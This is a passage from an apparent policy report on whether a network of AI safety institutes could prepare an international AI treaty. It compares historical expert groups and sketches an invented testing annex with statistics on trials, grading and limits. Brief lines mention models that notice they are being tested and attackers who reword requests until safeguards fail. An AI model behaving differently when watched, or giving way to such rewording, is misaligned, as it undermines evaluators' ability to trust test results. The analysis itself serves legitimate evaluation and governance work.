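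The choice of test matters too, because each government would worry about teaching the other how to draw out a model's hacking skill. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with technical information that isn't sensitive. The group could practise on public benchmarks such as Cybench, which the network has already used, and leave harder tests for later.

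The US and Chinese governments would both have to approve a joint group, most likely through their bilateral dialogue. They could set up a technical group under the dialogue and then invite a few other institutes. The US could also exclude everyone else, since a bilateral group gives it more control. If it did, the network could still comment on what the group published, but it would have lost its best chance to shape a method that China accepts.

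None of this would guarantee that China agrees to a treaty. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the planned alert system would do little to change the competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. Shared test methods would likewise remove one excuse for refusing a treaty, but not the main reasons.

### Ten members and 193 states

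The network's ten members include the EU, so they represent 35 countries, 27 in the EU and eight outside it. These make up about 18% of the UN's 193 member states and have roughly 1.2 billion people, around one in seven of the world's population. Kenya is the only African member, and no member is in Latin America. India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025 but has not joined.

Many successful treaties began with a small group of countries, and small groups have advantages for technical work. Adan, Guest and Araujo point out that new members may bring less expertise and weaker cybersecurity, which would make the others more careful about what they share. They also doubt that every country needs an institute, and mention regional ones as an alternative. An institute for Latin America or the African Union could test models in the region's languages and represent dozens of countries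 at much lower cost than separate national institutes.

Adding members would do little by itself, however. Kenya has been a member since the launch but has played only a small part in the joint exercises. If the network invited Brazil, India and Indonesia to look more representative but let the same two institutes write everything, the new members would see that their role was token. Besides a vote, they would need computing power and trained staff, which the network has no common fund to pay for.

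How much the narrow membership matters depends on the network's role. If the network explains why two tests of a model gave different results, delegates will care mostly whether the explanation is right. If it writes a threshold, they will ask who chose it and whose companies it affects. A negotiating forum of 35 states would be in the weakest position, because the other 158 states would have no say in a text they might later be pressured to sign.

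### What the UN has that the network lacks

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. They write an annual report that summarises the evidence without telling governments what to do. The Dialogue is a meeting for all UN members, companies and other groups. The Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

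China's absence is the network's main gap, but China belongs to the UN and has experts on the panel. Governments that would distrust a summary of the evidence from the network's ten Western-leaning members may accept one from a panel that the whole Assembly appointed. Unlike any group of institutes, the Assembly can also create a committee of states, open to every country, with a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

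The network is much stronger technically than the panel, which reviews other people's research and has neither a laboratory nor agreements with AI companies for access to unreleased models. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has a mandate to write a treaty, and the Assembly restricted both to non-military uses of AI, which leaves out the one subject on which Trump and Xi announced an agreement in Shenzhen. The Dialogue ends in a summary by its co-chairs, so a delegation can state its position without having to settle anything.

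Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested a trade in which the network provides expertise and speed while the UN provides legitimacy and wider participation. In practice, the institutes could give the panel their test results and explain where they disagree. Delegates from Brazil or China would then read the institutes' evidence in a report that their own experts had been able to question. The network could do this immediately, because it requires no treaty text and the institutes already publish much of what the panel would need.

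American opposition is the main obstacle to a bigger UN role. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with only the US and Paraguay against. A majority can go ahead without the US. In 2019, the Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start work on the cybercrime convention over the objections of the US and most of Europe. The opponents then joined the negotiations and won changes to the text, but the US did not sign the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

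## Earlier expert groups and the agreements they fed

Governments have often asked technical experts, sometimes including those from rival powers, to do preparatory work for an agreement. Four such groups are useful comparisons for the network. Two worked on detecting nuclear tests, one on biological weapons and one on banks. Useful points of comparison are who gave each group its mandate, whether rivals took part, what the experts wrote, how much of it reached an agreement, how long this took and how it ended.

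### The Geneva experts of 1958

In the 1950s the US wanted a monitoring system before it would agree to a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study how to detect tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that a ban was a political question, then accepted in May. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the Soviets saw the scientists' meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans saw it as an inquiry into whether a treaty was feasible.

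Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They had the most trouble with underground tests, because a deep explosion can be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts accepted one way to tell the two apart, based on the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes the ground outward, so the first movement is upward at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it is downward at some stations. Stations must be closer to a smaller explosion to pick out this movement from the background noise, so a network that can identify smaller explosions needs more stations.

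The Americans calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify most explosions of one kiloton, about a fifteenth the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships, enough to identify most explosions of about five kilotons. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his plan.

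The CIA official Herbert Scoville describes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* how the experts reached agreement. Evidence changed the Soviets' position on detecting explosions by sound. They had proposed optimistic detection ranges, but three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 records of real tests and found much shorter ones. The Soviets accepted the result with minor changes. They took far longer to accept aircraft that would collect radioactive debris, apparently because they feared spying, and Scoville thought they were waiting for instructions from home. He considered their eventual agreement a political concession, although the meeting was officially technical.

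The experts did not settle whether a suspicious event would automatically lead to an inspection or whether a government could veto one. Negotiators quickly took up the rest of their work. Treaty talks opened on 31 October, and within weeks the Soviet delegation introduced a draft of five short articles that relied on the experts' network for verification.

#### New data

The experts had based their seismic findings on a single underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958 the US carried out several more underground tests. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, the new signals were only about 60% as strong as scientists had expected from Rainier. An explosion of a given size therefore resembled a smaller earthquake than the experts had assumed, and smaller earthquakes are much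 more common. The first movement of the ground was also harder to see. American seismologists concluded that the experts' findings about five-kiloton explosions were closer to the truth for 20-kiloton ones.

On 30 December American officials decided they had to reopen the question. They expected the Soviets to be suspicious at first but probably accept the data. Instead, Soviet diplomats refused to consider it for months, and the scientists did not meet again until November 1959.

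Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes what happened when they did. Both teams worked from the American tests, but they fitted different formulas for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For one kiloton, the first formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the second 4.2. This seemingly small difference led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans concluded that there were 25,000, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000. Part of the dispute was about whether to include readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves. The Americans included them and the Soviets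 did not.

Every scientist sided with his own government, even though the American team included strong supporters of a test ban. Yet Barth found no evidence that the Americans had been instructed to emphasise disagreement or that the Soviets doubted their own arguments. Sincere experts can apparently split along national lines when the data leave enough to judgement. AI evaluation also leaves a good deal to judgement, as the institutes found when they disagreed about how hard to push a model in testing.

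In 1963, the US, the Soviet Union and the UK signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. The treaty allowed these tests partly because of doubts about seismology, but also because the US had wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets had offered three.

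The doubts were badly exaggerated, and the experts' original findings were closer to the truth than the correction to them. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero.

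#### A threshold that was not neutral

In 1960 the American and Soviet governments were willing to limit the underground test ban to explosions above seismic magnitude 4.75, though they still disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. American experts thought this magnitude corresponded to about 20 kilotons. Later measurements put it at about 10 kilotons at the Nevada test site and only 2.5 at the site the Soviets later developed in Kazakhstan. The same threshold would therefore have been about four times as strict for the Soviets as for the Americans, but nobody could have known this with any confidence in 1960.

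A treaty threshold based on an AI benchmark could have the same flaw. If the test software suited one company's models better than another's, a single threshold would be stricter for the first company because its models would score higher. The drafters might learn this only after the treaty was in force, when the side that benefited would have reason to resist a change.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

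The failure did at least lead to better science. An American panel recommended a large research programme, and in the early 1960s the Defense Department increased government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, according to Barth. But the diplomats in Geneva still lacked a regular way to use the results.

*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian member of the Group of Scientific Experts, traces the group's origin to another expert meeting in July 1973. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left convinced that occasional meetings would produce nothing concrete. They wanted a standing group with a clear mandate. Sweden submitted papers on the subject in March 1976, and on 22 July the body now called the Conference on Disarmament, where governments negotiate arms treaties, created the group.

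The group had to design a monitoring system, including the stations, communications and data-processing centres. Governments would decide whether to ban tests. The US attended the first session that August, and the Soviet Union had joined by the following summer. A Chinese expert was taking part by 1986. North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* reports that the group adopted every report, format and procedure unanimously.

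#### Three trials

The group tested its designs in three large trials.

| Dates | Countries | Data exchanged | Processing centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 37 | Brief measurements, mainly by telex | Washington, Moscow, Stockholm |
| April to June 1991 | 34 | Measurements and excerpts from recordings | The same three and Canberra |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | More than 50 | Continuous recordings | One, near Washington |

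The participants in 1984 sent their measurements over a telecommunications network belonging to the world's weather services, according to the Center for Seismic Studies' *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*. The network was slow but reached almost every country.

The 1991 trial was the most instructive, partly because much of it went wrong. Sixty stations supplied data for 42 days. Four centres processed it separately and compared results every day. Yet all four reported only about 40% of the events in the final lists, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). About a fifth of the measurements arrived late, and the centres could not match more than half of them to any event. Half the stations were in or around Europe, so the network picked up many European quarry blasts and had poor coverage of Africa and South America.

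The seismologists dealt with the disagreement mainly by replacing the four centres with one. When the institutes' scores diverged, they responded only by agreeing on prompts and software in advance. If a treaty needed one authoritative result, its parties might have to go further and choose a single laboratory to produce it. That would be harder to accept for AI than for earthquakes, because the laboratory would need access to companies' unreleased models.

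For the third trial, a prototype centre in Virginia issued a daily list of events for five years, except for one week in May 1995 when its database failed. The lists contained 99,212 events. In 1996 two teams analysed the same data independently and found that their lists differed mainly on events near the limit of what the system could detect. This is more reassuring for a scientific catalogue than for a treaty with a pass mark, because governments will dispute the results near the limit.

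#### What went into the treaty

Negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban finally began in January 1994, after 156 states had supported them at the UN, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Their mandate required the negotiators to take the experts' work into account. They divided their work between two groups, one on verification and one on legal and institutional questions.

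The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty follows the experts' seismic design closely. The plan for the third trial had 58 primary stations, which send data continuously, and 93 auxiliary ones, which send it on request. The treaty has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. Its networks for detecting radioactive material and sound in air and water follow the same general model. With the seismic stations, they bring the total to 321, as described in *Cheaters beware* (Dahlman, Mackby and colleagues, 2002). Many of the experts later worked for the treaty's organisation in Vienna, and Dahlman, who had chaired the group since 1983, led its working group on verification until 2006, according to the Asan Institute.

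Diplomats wrote most of the rest of the treaty. The five recognised nuclear powers agreed among themselves on the scope of the ban and parts of its verification, as the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) records. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, presented a complete text in June 1996. In July, 13 non-aligned countries tried to renegotiate its preamble but failed.

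The group had also avoided the most sensitive technical question, how to tell explosions from earthquakes. In 1991 it acknowledged that it had not yet worked on this, although it was crucial to a ban. Under the treaty, the centre in Vienna locates events and filters out those that look natural, but governments decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. This restraint probably helped the group avoid a repeat of 1959. The institutes could likewise report test results and leave the judgement to governments.

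The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In June 2026 the treaty's organisation still described its job as preparing for the treaty to take effect (CTBTO, 2026). Its monitoring system already works, however, and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

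The experts deserve only part of the credit for the treaty. North and Stead note that rapid political changes after the second trial removed old objections to sharing continuous data. Had the Cold War continued, the group might have done good technical work that never led to a treaty. But when governments were ready to negotiate, they already had a tested design, and they finished the treaty in less than three years.

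### Biological weapons and the protocol that failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking that its parties comply. In September 1991 the parties set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to identify and examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Any party could take part. The group held four sessions between March 1992 and September 1993 and identified 21 measures, according to the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993).

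The measures ranged from declarations and satellite surveillance to inspections, sampling and medical examinations. The experts considered what each could reveal, what it would cost and how it might affect research and trade secrets. They found that no single measure could conclusively separate permitted work from prohibited work, because equipment that makes vaccines can often make weapons too. But they thought the measures could increase confidence in compliance, especially when combined.

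They adopted the report by consensus and on schedule. Not everyone involved was strictly an expert, since the head of the American delegation was an arms control official with the rank of ambassador, according to FAS's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1993).

In 1994 the parties created a separate Ad Hoc Group rather than asking VEREX to turn its report into a treaty. The group's mandate, reprinted in Dando and Whitby (2025), was to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument, drawing on the VEREX measures where appropriate. By 1996 its chairman had assigned subjects such as definitions and compliance to officials from different countries, including Iran and the UK (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1996).

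In early 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who had also chaired VEREX, put forward a complete draft protocol. It relied mainly on declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations, so the experts' work had clearly influenced it. That July the US rejected the draft and said no amendment could fix it. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats, and that it would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. Other governments were unwilling to go ahead without the US, and the talks collapsed.

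VEREX is hard to blame for this, since it answered the question it had been asked. Its answer was cautious enough that supporters could cite the value of combined measures while opponents cited the weakness of each one. The failure came eight years later, after a change of government in Washington, over costs and benefits that no technical report could have settled.

This is the least encouraging precedent for an AI treaty, because the American objections would so readily apply to one. Inspectors of AI companies would also handle valuable commercial secrets, and a general-purpose model, like a fermenter, has both harmless and dangerous uses. Good technical preparation would not save a draft that the White House disliked. Second chances also come slowly. In October 2025 the parties to the convention still had compliance and verification on their agenda, according to the BWC Working Group's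 *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

### The Basel Committee's route around treaties

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has had far more influence than VEREX without producing any treaty. The central bank governors of ten countries set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses at banks abroad. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or banking supervisors, according to *International organizations*, a page by Poland's financial regulator, KNF. In its charter, the Committee states that its decisions "do not have legal force".

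The Basel Committee's best-known rule, from 1988, required banks to hold capital (money that can absorb losses) equal to at least 8% of their loans and other assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Member countries and many others wrote the rule into their national laws or regulations. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* reports that countries inside and outside the committee widely apply its standards in general, even though it has no legal personality and its agreements are not a formal source of law.

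The Basel Committee's standards take effect partly because of who its members are. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) explains that the committee develops guidelines by consensus and encourages members to use whatever authority they have to put them into effect. Banking supervisors usually have plenty of authority, so they can often impose at home the standards they agree to in Basel.

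Market power also helped. In January 1987 the US and the UK agreed on a common approach to bank capital. This put pressure on other countries, whose banks might have to follow it in New York and London, and the wider agreement came within a year or so. If the US and the EU agreed on how to test AI models, companies elsewhere would feel similar pressure, because few could afford to give up both markets.

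China's late entry to the committee is a more hopeful example. China's banking regulator drew on the Basel standard for its capital rules in 2004, five years before China became a member in 2009. An older KNF list shows China, Russia, India and the US as members. Chinese banks wanted to do business abroad, and following a familiar standard made that easier. Chinese AI companies with foreign customers might have the same motive to accept a test they did not design.

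This model has two weaknesses. A standard can spread widely and still be inadequate, as in 2007 and 2008, when banks that met the Basel minimum failed or needed rescue. Members can also retreat from standards they have agreed to. American regulators proposed rules for the last part of the post-crisis standards in 2023, then announced a much weaker version the following year after banks objected, and other members had no legal remedy.

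Banking and AI also differ in governments' incentives to act alone. A government has good reasons to want its own banks to be sound, whatever other countries do. It may feel the same about testing AI models before release, but it would prefer its rivals to be the first to limit how capable models may become. Voluntary standards are much better suited to testing than to capability limits.

### How much four cases can prove

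The same questions, put to all four groups, give quite different answers.

| | Geneva experts | Group of Scientific Experts | VEREX | Basel Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | US and Soviet leaders | Disarmament conference | Parties to the convention | Ten central bank governors |
| Rival powers | Both blocs | Both blocs, later China | Open to all parties | China and Russia joined later |
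| Experts' product | Plan for a network | Tested monitoring system | Assessment of 21 measures | Banking standards |
| Use in an agreement | Draft treaty only | Most of the seismic system | Part of a draft protocol | National laws, no treaty |
| Time taken | Seven weeks | 20 years | 18 months | 14 years to the capital rule |
| Outcome | Underground tests left out in 1963 | Treaty not in force, monitoring works | Talks collapsed in 2001 | Still active |

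This table can't be used to calculate the odds that an expert group will succeed. Historians have mostly not studied groups whose reports were ignored, so the selection probably makes expert groups look more successful than they are. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The two groups on nuclear tests come closest to a fair comparison, since they had the same subject and many of the same countries. The later group had much more time and data, which may explain its success, but so may the better science it had from the start and the timing of the Cold War's end.

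Even a few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. Rival powers can do serious technical work together, so China's rivalry with the US does not make a joint group on AI hopeless. The biological weapons talks showed that sound technical work does not guarantee a treaty.

None of the four groups wrote the main text of a treaty. In all three arms control cases, governments gave that job to diplomats, and in 1994 they created a new body for it, although they could have extended an existing body's mandate. This is only modest evidence against the network writing a first draft, because all four groups were set up with technical remits. The International Law Commission did draft a major treaty, but its members are lawyers, and a group of AI testers seems much more like the seismologists.

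### Where the network fits

The network already has several things in common with the two most successful groups. It is a standing body, which the Swedish researchers thought essential, and its members run practical trials and reach agreement by consensus. It is about the size of the original Basel Committee. It has also moved faster than the seismologists, who held their first large trial eight years after their group began. The institutes published joint results at the network's launch.

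The network's shortcomings are mostly political. The Group of Scientific Experts reported to a body that negotiated treaties and could use its designs. The network reports to no such body, and no negotiation on a general treaty for advanced AI is under way. Governments could give the network a mandate quickly, since the group's seismologists received theirs four months after Sweden's proposal. But with only a mandate, the network might wait years for negotiations to begin, as the seismologists did.

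China's absence from the network is a more serious problem. The Group of Scientific Experts was open to every member of the disarmament conference, so China could simply start attending. The network has no admission procedure, and Beijing is unlikely to see its British coordinator as neutral. Sweden, which belonged to neither Cold War alliance, supplied both chairmen of the Group of Scientific Experts. Singapore might be able to play that role for AI, since it has good relations with Washington and Beijing and has already led much of the network's technical work.

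To follow the Basel Committee's model instead, the institutes would need authority over companies in their own countries, which only the EU's AI Office now has. The others could ask their governments to write the network's guidance into national rules, but that would require a regulator willing to enforce it, and that conflicts with CAISI's instructions.

The seismologists could spend 20 years on their system without losing the value of their early work, because earthquakes in 1996 looked much as they had in 1976. AI tests go out of date far sooner, and no government can change that. At the seismologists' pace, the network would finish an excellent test only after the models it was designed for had gone out of use.

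## Writing the technical annexes

AI tests become outdated so quickly that whoever writes the annexes to an AI treaty will have to keep rewriting them. Researchers have published several ideas about what the institutes could do under an international agreement, and most involve this kind of technical work.

### What published proposals ask of the institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other researchers' proposals and outlines its own treaty, which would give the institutes the most power. Any company that used more than a certain amount of computing to train a model would have to let the institutes or other public bodies test the model during development. The institutes would set and revise that amount and judge whether the model's risks were acceptable. If the risks were unacceptable, the states would have to make the company pause.

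The paper's abstract describes a network of institutes "with authority to pause development". Its detailed recommendations are a little more modest, because states would enforce a pause. The institutes would still set and revise the compute threshold, the most important number in the treaty, but Scholefield and colleagues do not say who would draft the articles around it. The proposals they reviewed put the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a 10,000-fold disagreement that experts are unlikely to settle by calculation alone.

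In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) treats the network as the starting point for an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. The institutes would agree on the best way to test for a particular danger, and each would then apply that method under its own country's rules. Belfield argues that the method would then be a standard. Governments would settle general policy and risk thresholds at AI summits. This route depends on domestic rules that most members of the network don't have.

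*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups of countries that could write safety standards with the institutes' help. The ratings in the table are Fort's own judgements.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that endorsed the Seoul plan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
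| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad group, like the existing international standards committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Methods for interpreting how models work |

The Seoul group is nearly the same as the network. Fort thinks the institutes could take part in all three groups and keep their work consistent, so governments would not have to choose one. But safety thresholds, her example of work for the Seoul group, would fit poorly in a treaty that needs China, because she expects them to reflect the values and risk appetite of like-minded countries.

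Two sets of recommendations from just before the network's launch are less ambitious. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that diplomats run many international AI initiatives without much technical help. The G7 countries' code of conduct, for example, tells developers to evaluate risks but provides little guidance on how. CSIS wanted the network to supply such detail. Writing a treaty's technical annexes would be similar work, although the G7 code is voluntary.

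*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, summarises a report by The Future Society, a nonprofit. It recommends that members recognise one another's evaluations, so that a company would not have to repeat the same test in ten places. Its list of duties for a possible secretariat includes standardising evaluations, admitting members and raising money, but not writing treaty text.

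*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the only full treaty text among these proposals. It is meant to stop companies from building AI far more capable than humans. It assigns the technical work to a new Coalition Technical Body, which would propose changes to definitions and safeguards. The US and China could each veto the body's decisions. Several bracketed notes in the draft leave details to annexes that nobody has written, including a precise definition of an AI chip and the first rules for monitoring training.

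None of these six proposals makes the network the lead drafter of a treaty. This is weak evidence against the idea, because four of the six date from before the network's first meeting and several are not about treaties. But the writing that researchers give the institutes is usually a definition, a threshold or a test method, and these belong in an annex.

### A testing duty, line by line

An example makes it easier to judge how much of an annex the institutes could write. The text below is an invented illustration and does not come from any proposal. It would create a duty to test powerful models before release, and the main article could be a single sentence:

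> Each party shall ensure that no developer in its jurisdiction releases a covered model until the developer has tested it under Annex A, reported the results and, if the model exceeds the limit in Annex A, added safeguards and tested it again.

That sentence might last for decades. Nobody could apply it, however, without an annex like this one.

| Line | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and any model derived from one |
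| Test | Requests for help with attacking a power grid, drawn at random from a secret pool |
| Number of trials | 300, each with a different request and a new session |
| Grading | A language model grades every answer; people check all the answers it flags and a sample of the rest |
| Limit | At most 1% harmful answers, with 95% confidence |
| Reporting | Model version, settings, complete logs and every run of the test, sent to the national institute before release |

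#### Models covered

The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to its abilities, but a company can estimate it before training starts. The institutes could define how to count it, but this would be hard because, as Scholefield and colleagues note, experts disagree about whether to include later rounds of training and the computing a model uses to answer questions. The threshold itself is a choice for states. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI law identifies models with systemic risk using a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which covers more companies.

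#### The test

States would have to choose which danger to test for, and the institutes could then write the test requests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the network's members completed in July, advises evaluators never to adjust a test on the same questions they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final run. On that basis, the institutes would need to write 1,000 to 1,500 requests to have 300 for the final run.

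The institutes would also have to agree on methods they have not yet covered together. They left tests of a model's safeguards out of the guidance, including tests of whether it refuses harmful requests, which this annex would measure. They also left out evaluations of agents and the interpretation of results.

#### The number of trials

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a randomly chosen request with probability p. The chance that it gives none in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

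- (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

When a test produces no harmful answers, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the true rate of harmful answers. If the true rate were higher than this limit, the test would produce no harmful answers less than one time in 20.

The trials need to be independent. If an evaluator saved effort by writing 30 requests and trying each one ten times, and the model always treated the same request in the same way, the 300 trials would contain only as much information as 30, and the upper bound would be 9.5%. The network's guidance recommends several trials per question to measure how much a model's answers vary, but doesn't fix a number. Such repetition is useful, but it can't replace a wide range of requests.

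The bound also applies only to requests like those in the pool. A real attacker would not choose a request at random, and would keep trying new wordings until one worked.

#### Grading

The calculation so far assumes that the graders catch every harmful answer. If they catch only 90%, the chance that a trial produces a harmful answer they catch is 0.9p. The upper bound on p then becomes 0.0099 / 0.9, or about 1.1%.

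At 1.1%, the bound is above the invented annex's limit, so a model with a perfect score on 300 trials would no longer meet the requirement. The developer would need 332 clean trials instead. If the graders caught only half the harmful answers, the bound would be about 2%. Automated judges made frequent mistakes in the network's joint exercises, so the annex could not assume that they work well.

Under the network's guidance, evaluators should compare automated graders with human ones on a representative sample of answers. But if 1% of answers are harmful, a sample of 300 will contain only about three harmful ones, far too few to estimate the automated graders' catch rate. The institutes would have to build a separate set with many known harmful answers. Even if the graders caught 90 out of 100 of these, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 84%, which would raise the bound to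 about 1.2%.

#### Reporting

Much of the reporting line could come almost directly from the network's guidance on logs, settings and uncertainty. Under the guidance, evaluators should also report any sign that the model suspected it was being tested, and record who ran the model, because the same model can have different abilities depending on the provider.

The annex would need a stricter rule on repeated tests than a research guide does. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without one. If its developer could run the test ten times and report only the best run, the chance of at least one clean result would rise to about 40%. The annex should therefore require developers to register each test in advance and report every run.

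#### The limit

The institutes can calculate how many trials it takes to support a limit of 1%, but not whether that limit is acceptable. If users made a million such requests in a year, a model at the limit would give 10,000 harmful answers. Governments might tolerate that for advice on petty fraud, but surely not for detailed help with a biological weapon. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no harmful answers, and a limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000.

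Before the network's launch, Adan and colleagues also called the acceptable level of risk a normative question and recommended leaving it outside the network. The institutes could still tell states what it would cost to test for each possible limit and how often the test would be wrong.

### Keeping an annex up to date

Nearly every line of the invented annex would need changes within a few years. States have found several ways to update technical rules without renegotiating a whole treaty, and these differ mainly in who has to agree to the update.

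#### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals can adopt an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. The secretariat must send them the proposal at least six months before they meet, according to a text of the protocol published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. They try to reach consensus first, and if they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote. Under a later amendment, published by UNEP, the votes in favour must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties.

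Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. A change can be as small as a single number. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula that caps HCFCs, substitute chemicals that also damage ozone. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* shows that the parties used the procedure at four meetings between 1990 and 1997, and they have used it several times since.

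Expert panels make these decisions easier. At least every four years, they assess the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the cost and availability of substitutes. The parties decide what to do with the findings. Similar assessment work would be a natural role for the institutes, which could report each year whether a test had become too easy or models had learned to recognise it.

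Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could divide changes the same way. The parties could vote to change the 1% limit or the number of trials, but adding a new danger to the annex would require ratification.

#### Annex changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Changing the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention is hard. A majority of all the parties must vote for the change at a special conference, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. The parties can use a simpler procedure for purely administrative or technical changes to most of the annexes.

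Any party can propose such a change. The head of the treaty's organisation evaluates it, and an executive council of 41 states has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, it is approved. If a party does object, all the parties decide at their next conference, where they can also settle whether the change is technical. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later.

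The process should take about a year if nobody objects. States used it to add Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England. The US, Canada and the Netherlands made a proposal in October 2018, and the new entries took effect in June 2020. Twenty months is quick for a treaty with 193 member states, but AI models went from being unable to do UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks to solving most of them in twelve months.

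#### Codex standards in trade law

The third method is incorporation by reference. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, to which nearly every country belongs, adopts voluntary food standards, such as the maximum amount of a pesticide on apples. These standards gained legal weight in 1995, when members of the new World Trade Organization (WTO) referred to them in an agreement on food safety. Food rules that conform to a Codex standard are presumed to comply with the agreement. A country that wants stricter rules must justify them scientifically.

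WTO members don't have to amend their agreement when Codex adopts a new standard. Fort describes the same effect in national law, where voluntary standards can become binding once a regulation refers to them. An AI treaty could require developers to test models "in accordance with the current guidance of the network", and each new edition of that guidance would then change what they had to do.

This is the fastest and riskiest way to give the network's work legal force. Once a standard has legal weight, governments fight over it. In July 1995, Codex members adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The US then used the new standards in a WTO case against the European ban on hormone-treated beef. It won in 1998, mainly because the Europeans had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The network's members could have similar fights over each edition of their guidance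 if it could block an American product.

#### A faster combination

| Method | Experts' part | Who decides | Time until a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Regular assessments | All parties, by vote if necessary | About a year at best |
| Chemical weapons annex | Evaluation of each proposal | All parties, by silence or at a conference | About a year without an objection |
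| Codex reference | Safety assessments | Codex members, by vote if necessary | On adoption, after years of drafting |
| Emergency change in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Director-general proposes and acts | The US and China, after 30 days | Immediate |

To keep pace with AI, the emergency rule would let the head of the technical body change a computing threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China both approved it. The rule would be very useful for closing a dangerous gap, but a company could hardly plan around thresholds that might lapse a month later.

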